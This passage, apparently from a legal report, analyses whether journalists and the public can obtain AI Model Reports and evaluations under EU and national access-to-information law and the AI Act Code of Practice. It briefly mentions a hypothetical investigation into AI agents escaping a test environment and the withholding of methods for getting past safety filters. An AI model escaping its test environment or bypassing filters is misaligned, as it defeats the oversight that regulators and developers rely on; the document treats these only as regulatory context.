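The applicant could also argue that the investigation covers much less than the report does. The Ombudsman made this point about X, reasoning that a platform's reports deal with similar subjects every year, so one narrow investigation could keep them all from the public. Similarly, publishing a model's biology test results would not obviously harm an investigation into agents escaping from a test environment, even if the same model was involved. But a court that applied *EnBW* strictly might reply that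 the presumption protects the whole file.

### When a public interest overrides secrecy

An applicant who cannot defeat the presumption can still try to prove an overriding public interest, but the courts set a high standard. In *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*, the company failed because it relied only on its own interest as the recipient of the aid. EnBW described itself as "utterly dependent" on the cartel file. The Court wanted to know why EnBW needed all the documents, but EnBW had not explained this, according to the judgment quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Access to information as a procedural right of a cartel victim* (2014).

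*Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (T-158/19) is the closest case on AI. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked for documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces at the border. The agency, which managed the funding, withheld much of the material to protect the companies and universities involved.

In December 2021 the General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour. It held that general discussion of the law and ethics of such technology was not commercially sensitive and could not be withheld on that ground, but that the agency could protect passages about the project's own tools and methods. The court recognised a public interest in democratic debate about surveillance technology, but considered that publishing the project's results would serve it well enough. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September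 2023 (C-135/22 P).

The AI Office could use the second half of that judgment to argue that a developer's published safety report already informs the public, so nobody needs the confidential version. An applicant could answer that the developer chose what to publish, and that the request is meant to check whether it left something out. That answer would be much stronger with evidence of an omission.

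The public interest in disclosure prevailed in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four technical standards on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and the bodies that wrote them sold copies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

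This reasoning does not easily extend to a Model Report, because the report imposes no rules on the public. The judgment would give far more support to a request for access to harmonised standards under the AI Act. The public could therefore have a stronger right to read the standard a model must meet than to read the evidence on whether the model meets it.

The AI Act has no rule for dangerous capabilities like the one that helps applicants for environmental information. EU legislation treats disclosure of information on emissions into the environment as being in the overriding public interest, so the commercial exception does not apply and no weighing of interests is needed. The General Court applied this rule in *Tweedale* and *Hautala* in 2019, when it annulled refusals to release studies on the toxicity of glyphosate, a weedkiller.

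The European Commission and the European Ombudsman disagree on whether an interest in safety is a public interest. In the X case, the Commission argued that wanting to understand a platform's risks is a private interest, and that adding private interests together does not create a public one. The Ombudsman replied that the harm from large platforms can threaten society as a whole, and cited the fast development of AI as a further reason for timely information.

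The Ombudsman's view is more convincing for the risks described in a Model Report, because an attack planned with an AI model could kill people who never use the model, whereas people can choose not to use a social network. But the applicant would still have to show precisely how the requested pages would help protect the public, as general appeals to transparency are not enough.

An applicant would have a better chance of obtaining a decision against a developer than the evidence behind it. In *Schenker* (T-534/11), which Lenaerts discusses, the General Court found an overriding public interest in access to a non-confidential version of a cartel decision that the Commission had not yet published. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish its decisions about models, so relying on this judgment could be the public's best way to obtain one.

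### A request for biological-risk results

Suppose a journalist in Lisbon asks the AI Office for the sections of a Model Report that cover biological weapons. The model has been on sale for four months, and the Commission has not opened a case. The developer has announced that the model's biological risk is acceptable but has published no scores. When the Office consults the developer, it objects to any release.

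The table lists predictions of what a court would accept if the Office had to justify its refusal passage by passage. They are inferred from the cases above, since no court has considered such a report. The Office's first reply might well be more restrictive.

| Part of the report | Main exception | Likely outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Commercial interests | Withheld, except for anything already public | High |
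| Scores | Commercial interests, possibly public security | Overall scores released, detailed breakdown withheld | Medium |
| Test prompts and the model's answers | Public security | Withheld | High |
| Safeguard gaps | Public security | Methods withheld, failure rates possibly released | High for methods, low for rates |
| Acceptability argument | Commercial interests, possibly decision-making | Released in part | Low |

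The architecture is the easiest part to classify. A rival could learn from it how to build a better model, and the journalist would learn little from it about biological weapons. The developer could easily give the specific explanation that PTC did not.

The case for withholding the prompts and answers is nearly as clear. An answer that helps with a dangerous experiment could also help someone who reads it in the report. Even a harmless prompt might have to stay secret to keep the test reliable.

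The scores would be the most disputed part of the report. The developer's fear of losing customers over a bad result is a weak reason for secrecy, as discussed earlier. The Office could argue that the scores would show an attacker which model to choose. That concern is plausible, and judges review security assessments lightly. The argument is weaker for a single overall score, particularly if competitors publish theirs, than for a table showing which steps in making a weapon the model handles best.

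On safeguards, the Office could withhold the methods for getting past a filter. The filter's failure rate would help an attacker less, but a high rate could still encourage people to try. A court might accept that as a reason to withhold the rate if the Office explained how it applied to this particular model, so predicting whether the Office could withhold it is little better than guessing.

The acceptability argument is the developer's explanation of why the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. *Breyer* is the best guide to whether this argument can be withheld. In that case, the General Court let the agency protect the tools but not withhold the legal and ethical discussion as commercially sensitive. General reasoning about how much risk society should tolerate resembles that discussion, while details of the developer's safety margins and internal methods resemble the tools.

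The Office might also claim that it is still assessing the report and that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision. In *PTC*, a similar argument failed because the authorities had already approved the drug. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it may never take a decision that clearly ends its assessment. A court would probably ask the Office which decision was pending and reject indefinite supervision as a reason for refusal.

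The journalist could argue that an overriding public interest justifies releasing the scores, the failure rates and the acceptability argument, but only where the Office withheld them to protect commercial interests or decision-making. A specific reason would help, for example that biosecurity researchers could use the scores to check the developer's public statement.

If the Commission opened a case against the developer before giving the journalist its final reply, it could probably refuse all five parts together. The journalist could still argue that the case had nothing to do with biology. If that failed, the practical option would be to wait for the case to end and ask again, though the developer might have withdrawn the model by then.

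## Can national freedom-of-information laws open another route?

Someone who cannot get a document from the Commission may try a national authority that has a copy. Regulation 1049/2001 does not cover national authorities, so a file held by a German or Irish authority falls under that country's freedom-of-information law. Article 78 of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which seems to allow those laws to apply to some extent. But national authorities will seldom have a Model Report to disclose.

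### What a national authority might have

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a national authority is likely to have, at most, an extract the AI Office sent to help with a blocked investigation, papers a downstream provider received from the model's developer, or an incident report a signatory sent it directly.

Even these will be rare until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, so in late 2026 probably very few national files contain unpublished technical detail about a frontier model. Ireland may eventually collect more of it than most countries, because many American technology companies have their European base in Dublin and the Irish authority would receive copies of the AI Office's requests about some of those companies' AI systems.

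### Documents that came from the AI Office

Article 5 of Regulation 1049/2001 covers requests to a Member State for a document "originating from an institution". Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Documents in the Member States* (2001), the Member State must consult the institution unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The Member State's decision must not jeopardise the regulation's objectives, and it can also refer the request to the institution.

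A national authority that consults the AI Office can still overrule its objections, because the regulation does not amend national access laws. Recital 15, in a copy from CVCE (2006), confirms this but adds that Member States should take care not to hamper the regulation's application. The authority would therefore need a good reason to release something that the Commission would have to withhold under the EU exceptions. If it refers the request instead, the Commission applies those exceptions itself and the applicant loses any advantage the national law offered.

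It is less clear whether a developer's report "originates" from the Commission when the AI Office forwards it. The developer wrote it, but the national authority has it only because the Office sent it. The broader reading, that it does, seems better because consultation would otherwise not cover the most sensitive documents the Office shares. Article 5 does not apply to documents that a national authority obtained directly from a company.

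### What *Baumeister* decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 86/18* (2018) describes the leading case on secrecy in national regulators' files. Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German company that ran a Ponzi scheme. He asked BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, for audit reports, internal papers and correspondence about the company, but BaFin refused.

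In 2008 a Frankfurt court ordered BaFin to release the documents, except those that contained business secrets or related to the British financial regulator. The dispute eventually reached Germany's Federal Administrative Court. That court asked the Court of Justice whether, under the 2004 directive on markets in financial instruments, everything a supervised company submits and everything the supervisor writes about it is automatically confidential.

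The answer, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018), was no. Information in the file is confidential only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is not public.
2. Its disclosure is likely to harm the person who provided it, a third party or the proper functioning of the supervisory system.

The supervisor must apply this test to the circumstances at the time it considers the request, even if the information was clearly confidential when it arrived. The Court also applied the rule from *Evonik Degussa* that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years. The rule does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as information about a supervisor's methods and strategy.

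Under the judgment, the supervisor can disclose information that meets the confidentiality test only in the situations the directive lists. Member States can also keep the whole file secret, including the parts that are not confidential. The directive does not give the public a right of access, so Baumeister still had to rely on German law.

Under BaFin's internal guidance after the judgment, its specialist units are to decide on confidentiality, normally document by document. The guidance also suggests an index that records each document's classification. A national AI regulator could easily do the same with a short extract from the AI Office.

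### Does the reasoning apply to Article 78?

*Handle with Care* (2019), a commentary on the case, argues that the judgment has implications beyond finance. The judgment's two-part test fits Article 78 fairly well, because that article also protects companies' secrets and the effectiveness of supervision. But the two laws are worded differently, which could affect the result.

The Court gave "confidential information" a single meaning across the EU because the 2004 directive did not refer to national law on that point. Article 78 does refer to national law, but it probably does not let each country decide what is confidential, though a government could argue that it does. The reference concerns how authorities respect confidentiality, and the Trade Secrets Directive already defines a trade secret for the whole EU. National law can set the procedure and the penalties, but it should not be able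 to remove all protection from a trade secret.

Article 78 also uses the phrase "information and data", whereas the directive repeatedly uses "confidential information". The Court relied on that repetition when it held that information in a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential. A developer could therefore argue that Article 78 covers everything an authority obtains. The article's list of protected interests is a good counterargument, because keeping a published fact secret would protect none of them.

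Unlike the directive, Article 78 contains no general ban on disclosure with a closed list of exceptions, which leaves more room for national laws that weigh a company's interest against the public's. Even in finance, the Court required some weighing in two judgments of September 2018 (C-358/16 and C-594/16), summarised in Agence Europe's *National authorities must weigh up interests related to preserving professional secrecy*. Those cases concerned people who wanted documents to defend themselves or to prepare a legal claim, so they are less helpful to a journalist.

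The five-year rule should carry over most easily, because the Court took it from its general case law on business secrets. But applicants seeking training details that were new in autumn 2025 could not rely on it until autumn 2030, and by then the national authority should have deleted its copy if it no longer needs it.

### Ireland

Irish legislators addressed the question directly. The Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) creates an AI Office of Ireland, Oifig IS na hÉireann, to coordinate the country's AI regulators. The law took effect on 31 July 2026, except for two paragraphs of one definition (Department of Enterprise, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026*, 2026). The Department of Enterprise (2026) also promised further legislation that autumn, partly to reflect the EU's Digital Omnibus.

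Section 139 takes most of the Irish AI Office's records out of the Freedom of Information Act 2014 by adding the Office to a list of partly excluded bodies. Only records about the general administration of its functions remain open to requests. A journalist could therefore request records of the Office's administrative procedures but not a case file, even if nothing in the file was secret. The exclusion for Ireland's central bank is worded more narrowly. The Law Reform Commission's *Freedom of Information Act 2014* (2014) shows that, for companies the bank supervises, the exclusion covers records containing confidential financial, commercial or regulatory information.

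*Baumeister* lets Member States protect more of a supervisor's file than EU law requires, which suggests that EU law permits the Irish approach. But section 139 does not mention the other Irish regulators that enforce the AI Act. Unless another exclusion applies to them, they have to consider requests under the ordinary exemptions. Section 36 of the 2014 Act protects trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information, but an authority must release it if disclosure would better serve the public interest. Section 35 separately protects information given in confidence.

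The new law requires regulators to send the Irish AI Office copies of the serious incident notifications they receive about high-risk systems. The Freedom of Information Act could therefore cover a notification held by the regulator but not the copy held by the Office, so an applicant would do better to request it from the regulator.

Officials there have reason to be cautious, because they could be prosecuted for wrongly granting a request, whereas a wrongful refusal risks an appeal. Section 54 makes it a criminal offence to breach Article 78 without reasonable excuse. Section 64 also makes it an offence for staff and consultants to disclose commercially sensitive information, or anything else that their authority has declared confidential.

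Section 64 allows disclosure that is "required or permitted by law", which should include a release under the Freedom of Information Act. But section 41 of that Act requires authorities to refuse a request if EU law or another statute prohibits disclosure, so each law partly depends on the other. The most sensible way to resolve this is to ask whether Article 78 itself protects the information. If it does not, the authority should not be able to refuse a request just because it has decided to call the document confidential.

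### Germany

Germany's Freedom of Information Act, the *Informationsfreiheitsgesetz*, gives everyone a right to official information from federal authorities. Section 6 allows access to business secrets only if the company consents, and authorities do not weigh the public interest. Section 3(4) also excludes information covered by a legal duty of confidentiality or by professional or special official secrecy.

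The German law implementing the AI Act entered into force on 29 July 2026, the day after its publication, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), applies to AI systems and makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority. BaFin supervises AI systems directly connected with the regulated activities of the financial companies it oversees.

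The law's provisions on cooperation expressly bind BaFin's staff and contractors to secrecy, even after they leave. The wording closely follows the banking law clause at issue in *Baumeister*, but it also protects facts that the authorities themselves have an interest in keeping secret. The Federal Administrative Court had already read the older clause to cover such facts. If BaFin passes the information to another German authority, that authority's staff must keep it secret too.

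Those provisions do not impose a similar duty on the Bundesnetzagentur, whose staff must follow Article 78 and the general secrecy rules for officials. An applicant could argue that Article 78 is too heavily qualified to count as a duty of confidentiality under section 3(4). The argument might succeed for harmless parts of a document, but section 6 would still protect any business secrets in it.

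The new law also lets market surveillance authorities exchange business secrets with data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities when strictly necessary. Some of these bodies belong to Germany's states, so requests for their records would fall under state law. State rules differ, and not every state has a general freedom-of-information law.

### Sweden and the Netherlands

In Sweden, the constitutional Freedom of the Press Act gives the public access to official documents, including those an authority has received from outside. An authority can refuse access only under an exception in the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act. Chapter 30 of that act protects business information about companies under state supervision if disclosure can be assumed to harm the company. It covers only the kinds of supervision that the government has listed in an ordinance, so it applies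 to AI supervision only if the list includes it. Chapter 15 protects information received from a foreign body under a binding EU law if disclosure would probably make it harder for Sweden to take part in the cooperation. The AI Office's extracts could easily fall under chapter 15.

The Dutch Open Government Act, the *Wet open overheid*, has an absolute exception for business and manufacturing data that a company has given the government in confidence. For other competitively sensitive data, the authority must weigh the company's interest against the public's. If that data is more than five years old, an authority that withholds it must explain why the company's interest still outweighs the public's. This requirement resembles the five-year rule in *Baumeister*, but it does not apply to data covered by the absolute exception.

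### One request in four countries

Suppose a national authority is investigating a recruitment tool that may mark down older applicants. The AI Office has sent the authority a short extract from the model developer's documentation. One paragraph gives the exact proportions of the training data, and another describes a known weakness in how the model assesses long careers. A journalist asks the authority for both paragraphs.

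The authority should first consult the AI Office under Article 5, unless the answer is obvious. National law then determines when it must also hear the developer. A German authority must give the developer a month to comment if there are signs that the developer has a legitimate interest in secrecy. An Irish authority must notify the developer before releasing commercially sensitive information in the public interest. Under Swedish law, the authority should answer promptly, often within days, which leaves little time to consult anyone. If the extract describes the recruitment tool, the tool's maker may have an interest too.

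The table gives likely outcomes once the investigation has ended. While it is still open, all four countries' laws offer further grounds for refusal.

| Who has the extract | Training data proportions | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office of Ireland | Outside the information law | Outside the information law |
| Another Irish regulator | Withheld | Possibly released in the public interest |
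| Bundesnetzagentur | Withheld unless the developer consents | Released only if it is not a business secret or otherwise confidential |
| Swedish authority | Withheld if harm to the developer is likely | Released unless it would harm the developer or EU cooperation |
| Dutch authority | Withheld | Depends on whether the absolute exception applies |

The proportions are a typical trade secret, which Article 78 protects in every Member State, so they would probably stay secret. National law could affect whether the description of the weakness is disclosed, because a rival would gain little from it and job applicants have an obvious interest in knowing about it.

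The Dutch result is hard to predict because the developer gave the information to the Commission, not to the Dutch government. A court might treat the AI Office as only an intermediary and apply the absolute exception. Otherwise, the authority would have to weigh the public interest, and the journalist would have a much better chance.

If several authorities had received the same extract, the journalist could ask all of them, and one release would make it public everywhere. The AI Office might respond by sending less to authorities in countries with broader freedom-of-information laws. Under Article 75(3) it could not properly withhold something an investigation needed, but it could summarise the developer's documentation instead of copying it, and leave out details the authority did not need.

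## What from model reports and evaluations becomes public?

The AI Act does not require anyone to publish a Model Report. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must publish at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For general-purpose models, the Act itself requires providers to publish a summary of their training data and the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Anything else becomes public only if someone chooses to release it or an access request succeeds.

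| Item | Legal basis | Who publishes it | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Every provider | Details the official template does not ask for |
| List of models with systemic risk | Article 52(6) | The Commission | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Summary of the Framework and Model Report | Measure 10.2 of the Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
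| Model Documentation | Measure 1.2 of the Code, as an encouragement | Signatories that choose to | Anything |
| AI Office evaluations, scientific panel alerts, incident reports | None | Nobody has to | Everything |

### The summary of training content

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: to draw up technical documentation, to adopt a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the model's training content. Only the summary has to be public, and the exemption for open-source models does not remove the duty to publish it. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), although older models have another year to comply.

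Providers must follow a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes the summary as a comprehensive overview that lists the main data collections and explains the other sources. It is also meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. The level of detail depends on the source:

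- For the total amount of text, the provider picks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- It names the large public datasets it used.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states whether it has such licences and what types of content they cover, but does not have to name the other party.
- For data its crawlers collected from the web, it lists the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
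- It discloses whether it trained the model on its users' data or on the output of other models.

A newspaper can therefore check whether its website was a major source. The owner of a small blog learns much less, because a domain missing from the list may still be in the training data. Two developers that trained on 12 trillion and 40 trillion tokens would tick the same box, and neither would reveal what share of its data came from each source.

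The template protects trade secrets by requiring less detail where secrecy matters most. Providers do not choose what to redact, so summaries from different companies should be comparable, and readers can see when a provider has left a required field empty.

It is harder to establish whether a summary is true. The AI Office can compare it with the Model Documentation, because the official form for that document defines its categories of data source as the template does. The public does not have that document. The Act's recitals indicate that the Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, so an author who suspects an omission may have to prove it in court.

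### The list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. In doing so, the Commission must respect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets no deadline for the first version of the list.

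The Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines for providers but not to a list, and its announcement about enforcement from August 2026 describes the other tools and appointments in some detail without mentioning a list. The list could still be elsewhere on the Commission's website. An online claim that the Commission named three models in May 2026 cites no official source.

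Trade secrets would rarely justify leaving a model that is already on sale off the public list of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Listing the model would suggest only that it passed this threshold or that the Commission designated it for other reasons, which rivals can usually estimate themselves.

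The Commission would have good reason to wait until launch before listing an unreleased model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, which may be months before release, and listing the model then could reveal the company's plans. The Commission might also wait if the provider argues under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

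Without a public list of models with systemic risk, other documents are harder to find. The European Commission publishes the names of the companies that signed the Code, but those names do not show which companies have such a model, or which of their models qualify. Someone who wants to request a Model Report therefore has to guess whether one should exist. The guess is easy for the best-known frontier models but harder for a mid-sized European developer or a company that has heavily modified someone else's model.

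### What signatories must publish about risk

Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the duty to publish information about systemic risk. Most phrases in this one-paragraph measure limit the duty.

Signatories only have to publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A signatory can therefore conclude that it need not publish anything, and if it does publish, it need only include what is necessary. The Measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, but in practice the signatory will decide first, and the AI Office can disagree afterwards.

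Other parts of the Code make it difficult for a signatory to argue that publication is never necessary because it has assessed the risks itself and the AI Office has the full report. When signatories assess their own models, they are expected to gather information about the wider market, for instance by analysing the capabilities of other companies' models. They can do this properly only if those companies publish something. According to the Code's recitals, it is also important to involve academics and civil society in understanding what models do, and every Measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

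On that reading, some publication will usually be necessary for a model that is more capable than anything already on the market. But it is harder to show that a publication is necessary than that it would be useful, and a company that published only two pages could plausibly argue that they were enough.

The signatory publishes "a summarised version" of its Framework and Model Report. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. The Measure sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework. Signatories must also publish updates where necessary, but the Measure sets no deadline for the original summary or the updates. The AI Office normally gets the full Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, but the public summary could appear weeks later without clearly breaching the Code.

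The signatory may remove two kinds of information from the summary: details that would undermine its safety or security measures, such as the wording of a prompt that gets past a filter, and "sensitive commercial information". The Code does not define the second term, which seems broad enough to cover a poor test result that is not a trade secret.

Measure 10.2 does not require the signatory to weigh the public interest before it removes something, or to show where it has removed something. If a summary does not mention tests on biological weapons, a reader cannot tell whether the signatory removed the results or never ran the tests.

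### Models that need no summary

A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

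1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause large-scale harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

If a developer releases a flagship model and later a smaller, cheaper version, the smaller version could well qualify for the exemption. A new flagship that outperforms the old one on hacking tests could not, so the exemption should not cover the models the public has most reason to worry about.

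The exemption can leave the public with no official information about either model, because a reference model released before the Code may never have had a public summary and the new model does not need one. The AI Office still receives a Model Report for the new model, including the signatory's reasons for considering it as safe as the reference model.

A similar exemption applies to frameworks, but only if all of the signatory's models count as similarly safe or safer. A company developing frontier models could hardly meet that condition.

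### The full report and the public summary

The table compares what Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require in the report to the AI Office with the minimum public disclosure that Measure 10.2 requires if publication is necessary.

| Subject | Report to the AI Office | Required public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training | High-level description | Nothing |
| Intended behaviour | Principles, refused topics and system prompt | Nothing |
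| Size of the systemic risks | Estimates, with reasons | High-level description |
| Model evaluations | All relevant results and how testers obtained them | High-level description of the results |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five from each relevant evaluation | Nothing |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification and safety margins | Nothing explicit |
| When that justification would fail | Foreseeable conditions | Nothing |
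| Safety measures | All of them, with their limitations | High-level description, without details that would weaken them |
| Security measures | All of them, and how they meet the company's security goal | High-level description, without details that would weaken them |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, within confidentiality agreements | Nothing |
| Plans for the next six months | High-level description | Nothing |
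| Discoveries that change the risk landscape | Information the Office needs to understand them | Nothing |

Some of these gaps matter little. The public does not need a company's development plans to judge a model already on sale, and publishing them could help competitors.

The most important omission is probably the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could publish a summary that reported a worrying test result and listed its safeguards without explaining why it considered them sufficient. This justification is arguably part of the "systemic risk assessment results", since the Code treats deciding whether a risk is acceptable as a stage of the assessment. But the Code covers the justification and the results in separate Measures, and a signatory could rely on that to leave the justification out.

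The duty to publish a summary is also difficult to enforce. The Code bases it on Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) of the Act, neither of which mentions publication. If a signatory ignored Measure 10.2, the Commission could fine it only for infringing the Act. The Commission would probably have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk because it kept the information private. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has no such duty, but xAI does.

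### How the duty shrank

The first draft of the Code, which appeared on 14 November 2024 according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, would have made much more public. Model providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records this objection and, in response, allows more redactions and accepts companies' already published model cards or system cards as a substitute.

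The second draft was still considerably stricter than the final text.

| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| What signatories publish | Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards | Summaries of both |
| When they publish | In every case | If and as far as necessary for systemic risk |
| Commercial information they may remove | Sensitive information, if disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society | Sensitive information |
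| Safety information they may remove | Information that would substantially increase systemic risk | Information that would undermine safeguards |
| Suggested deadline | Five days after release for a model, 15 working days after it goes to the AI Office for a Framework | None |
| Exemption for similarly safe models | None | Yes |

Under the second draft's balancing test (third row), a company that wanted to withhold a commercially sensitive failure rate would have had to consider how useful the figure was to society. The final Code dropped that test, so the company has to consider only whether the figure is sensitive.

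A group of model providers continued to object in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which does not name them. The paper argues that parts of the publication duty fall outside the Act and create confidentiality and security problems, and that the drafters should remove any parts without "tangible safety benefits". The companies marked every page "Confidential", but the paper is now public in the German parliament's lobbying register.

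The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) required signatories to publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks, but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". It also dropped all performance indicators, including the suggested publication deadlines.

Industry groups wanted further cuts. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations called the third draft of the Code of Practice an encouraging but insufficient step and considered its reporting duties too cumbersome. Hugging Face (2025), by contrast, wanted a stronger commitment to public disclosure in its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, because it thought disclosure would help safety, innovation and fair competition.

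The drafters acknowledged that they relaxed the duty between the first and second drafts because providers complained. The later changes also match what providers wanted, but that does not prove lobbying caused them. The drafters also had a legal reason to narrow the duty, since the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, which does not require them to publish risk reports. Tying publication to the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, which Article 55 does require, let the drafters keep some of the duty without clearly exceeding the Act.

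The final Code gave providers only part of what they wanted. The position paper argued that outside assessors should not be allowed to publish their results, because publication could discourage cooperation. The Code instead protects independent evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, provided they meet conditions such as respecting user data and following the provider's disclosure procedure. The provider normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The second draft of the Code had suggested a 60-day notification period.

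An evaluator hired before release may have less freedom to publish, because the Code leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place and a company could include a publication ban in the contract. The public may therefore learn more about a dangerous weakness from an independent laboratory that tests the released model than from the company's own summary.

### Documentation that companies may choose to release

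The publication rule for the Model Documentation is even weaker. Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) says signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose all or part of it to the public. A company that considers disclosure and decides against it has followed this provision. Contact details are the only information signatories must publish under this Measure.

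The official form limits who can get the most sensitive details. Only the AI Office can get the model's exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers see which of eight ranges it falls in, the highest being more than a trillion. The AI Office and national authorities can learn how much energy the training used, but downstream providers are not entitled to know. All three can get the types of training data and the broad categories of source.

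The easiest fields to publish are those that every downstream provider receives, such as the release date, the acceptable use policy and the maximum input size. A company that gives the same facts to thousands of customers would struggle to call them secret, unless it requires each customer to sign a confidentiality agreement. Energy use is harder to publish because a competitor might use the figure to estimate how much computing power the training took. But Hugging Face regretted that the third draft limited energy information and certain evaluations to authorities, because downstream providers could use them to decide where a model is safe to deploy.

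Companies also argued over what the form should contain. The position paper on the second draft proposed ranges in place of exact parameter counts, and the final form uses them for everyone except the AI Office. An unsigned industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to describing how a model's architecture departs from the standard one. The final form includes only a general description, with a recommended length of about 20 words. The same paper called for removing the figure for the computing power a model uses to answer questions, but the drafters kept it.

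Although the form goes to regulators, what it includes affects what the public can learn. An access request can produce only what the AI Office holds, so a fact left off the form will probably stay with the company unless the Office asks for it separately.

### Evaluations, alerts and incident reports

Article 92 of the Act does not require the Commission to publish the results when it tests a model. In August 2026, the Commission announced Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation. It did not promise in the announcement to publish any test results.

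The Commission could still publish some findings if it removed what Article 78 protects. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes showed that this is feasible by publishing joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The evaluations reported how the models performed on biology and hacking tasks without disclosing the most dangerous material. Both companies had cooperated voluntarily. A company that the Commission had compelled to give access might resist publication more strongly, particularly if the results could lead to a fine.

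The Commission would still need to keep its test questions secret. A short statement that a model exceeded a particular danger level would not reveal them, and it would give customers and other governments much of the information they need.

The Act does not require the scientific panel's qualified alerts to the AI Office to be made public, although it does require this for panel members' declarations of interests. Some delay in publishing alerts is sensible because an alert expresses a suspicion that the Office has not yet investigated, and naming the model could harm a company that has done nothing wrong. That reason is weaker once the Office has finished investigating. If the Office took no action on an alert from a majority of the panel, the public might never learn that the alert existed.

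The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to keep the records behind their serious incident reports for at least five years, but it does not require them to publish the reports or a summary of them.

The dates, model name and type of harm in an incident report would be fairly safe to release because, unlike the analysis of what went wrong, they would seldom help an attacker. The AI Office could also publish anonymous statistics, such as the yearly number of incidents in each category, without naming companies or describing their methods. But because there are so few frontier developers, readers might still work out which company was involved in a rare type of incident.

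The Commission has promised to keep confidential what people send through its complaint and whistleblower tools and through the separate channel for downstream providers. This protects sources, but it also means a customer who complains about missing documentation cannot expect the Commission to tell the provider's other customers.

### What companies have published

The largest developers were already publishing more than Measure 10.2 requires before the Code existed. They usually publish two documents: a framework setting out the company's general policy on dangerous capabilities, and a system card or model card about a particular model. Companies may not label a card as the summary that the Code requires, but a card that describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards would seem to satisfy the Measure anyway. The Code's second draft expressly accepted such cards.

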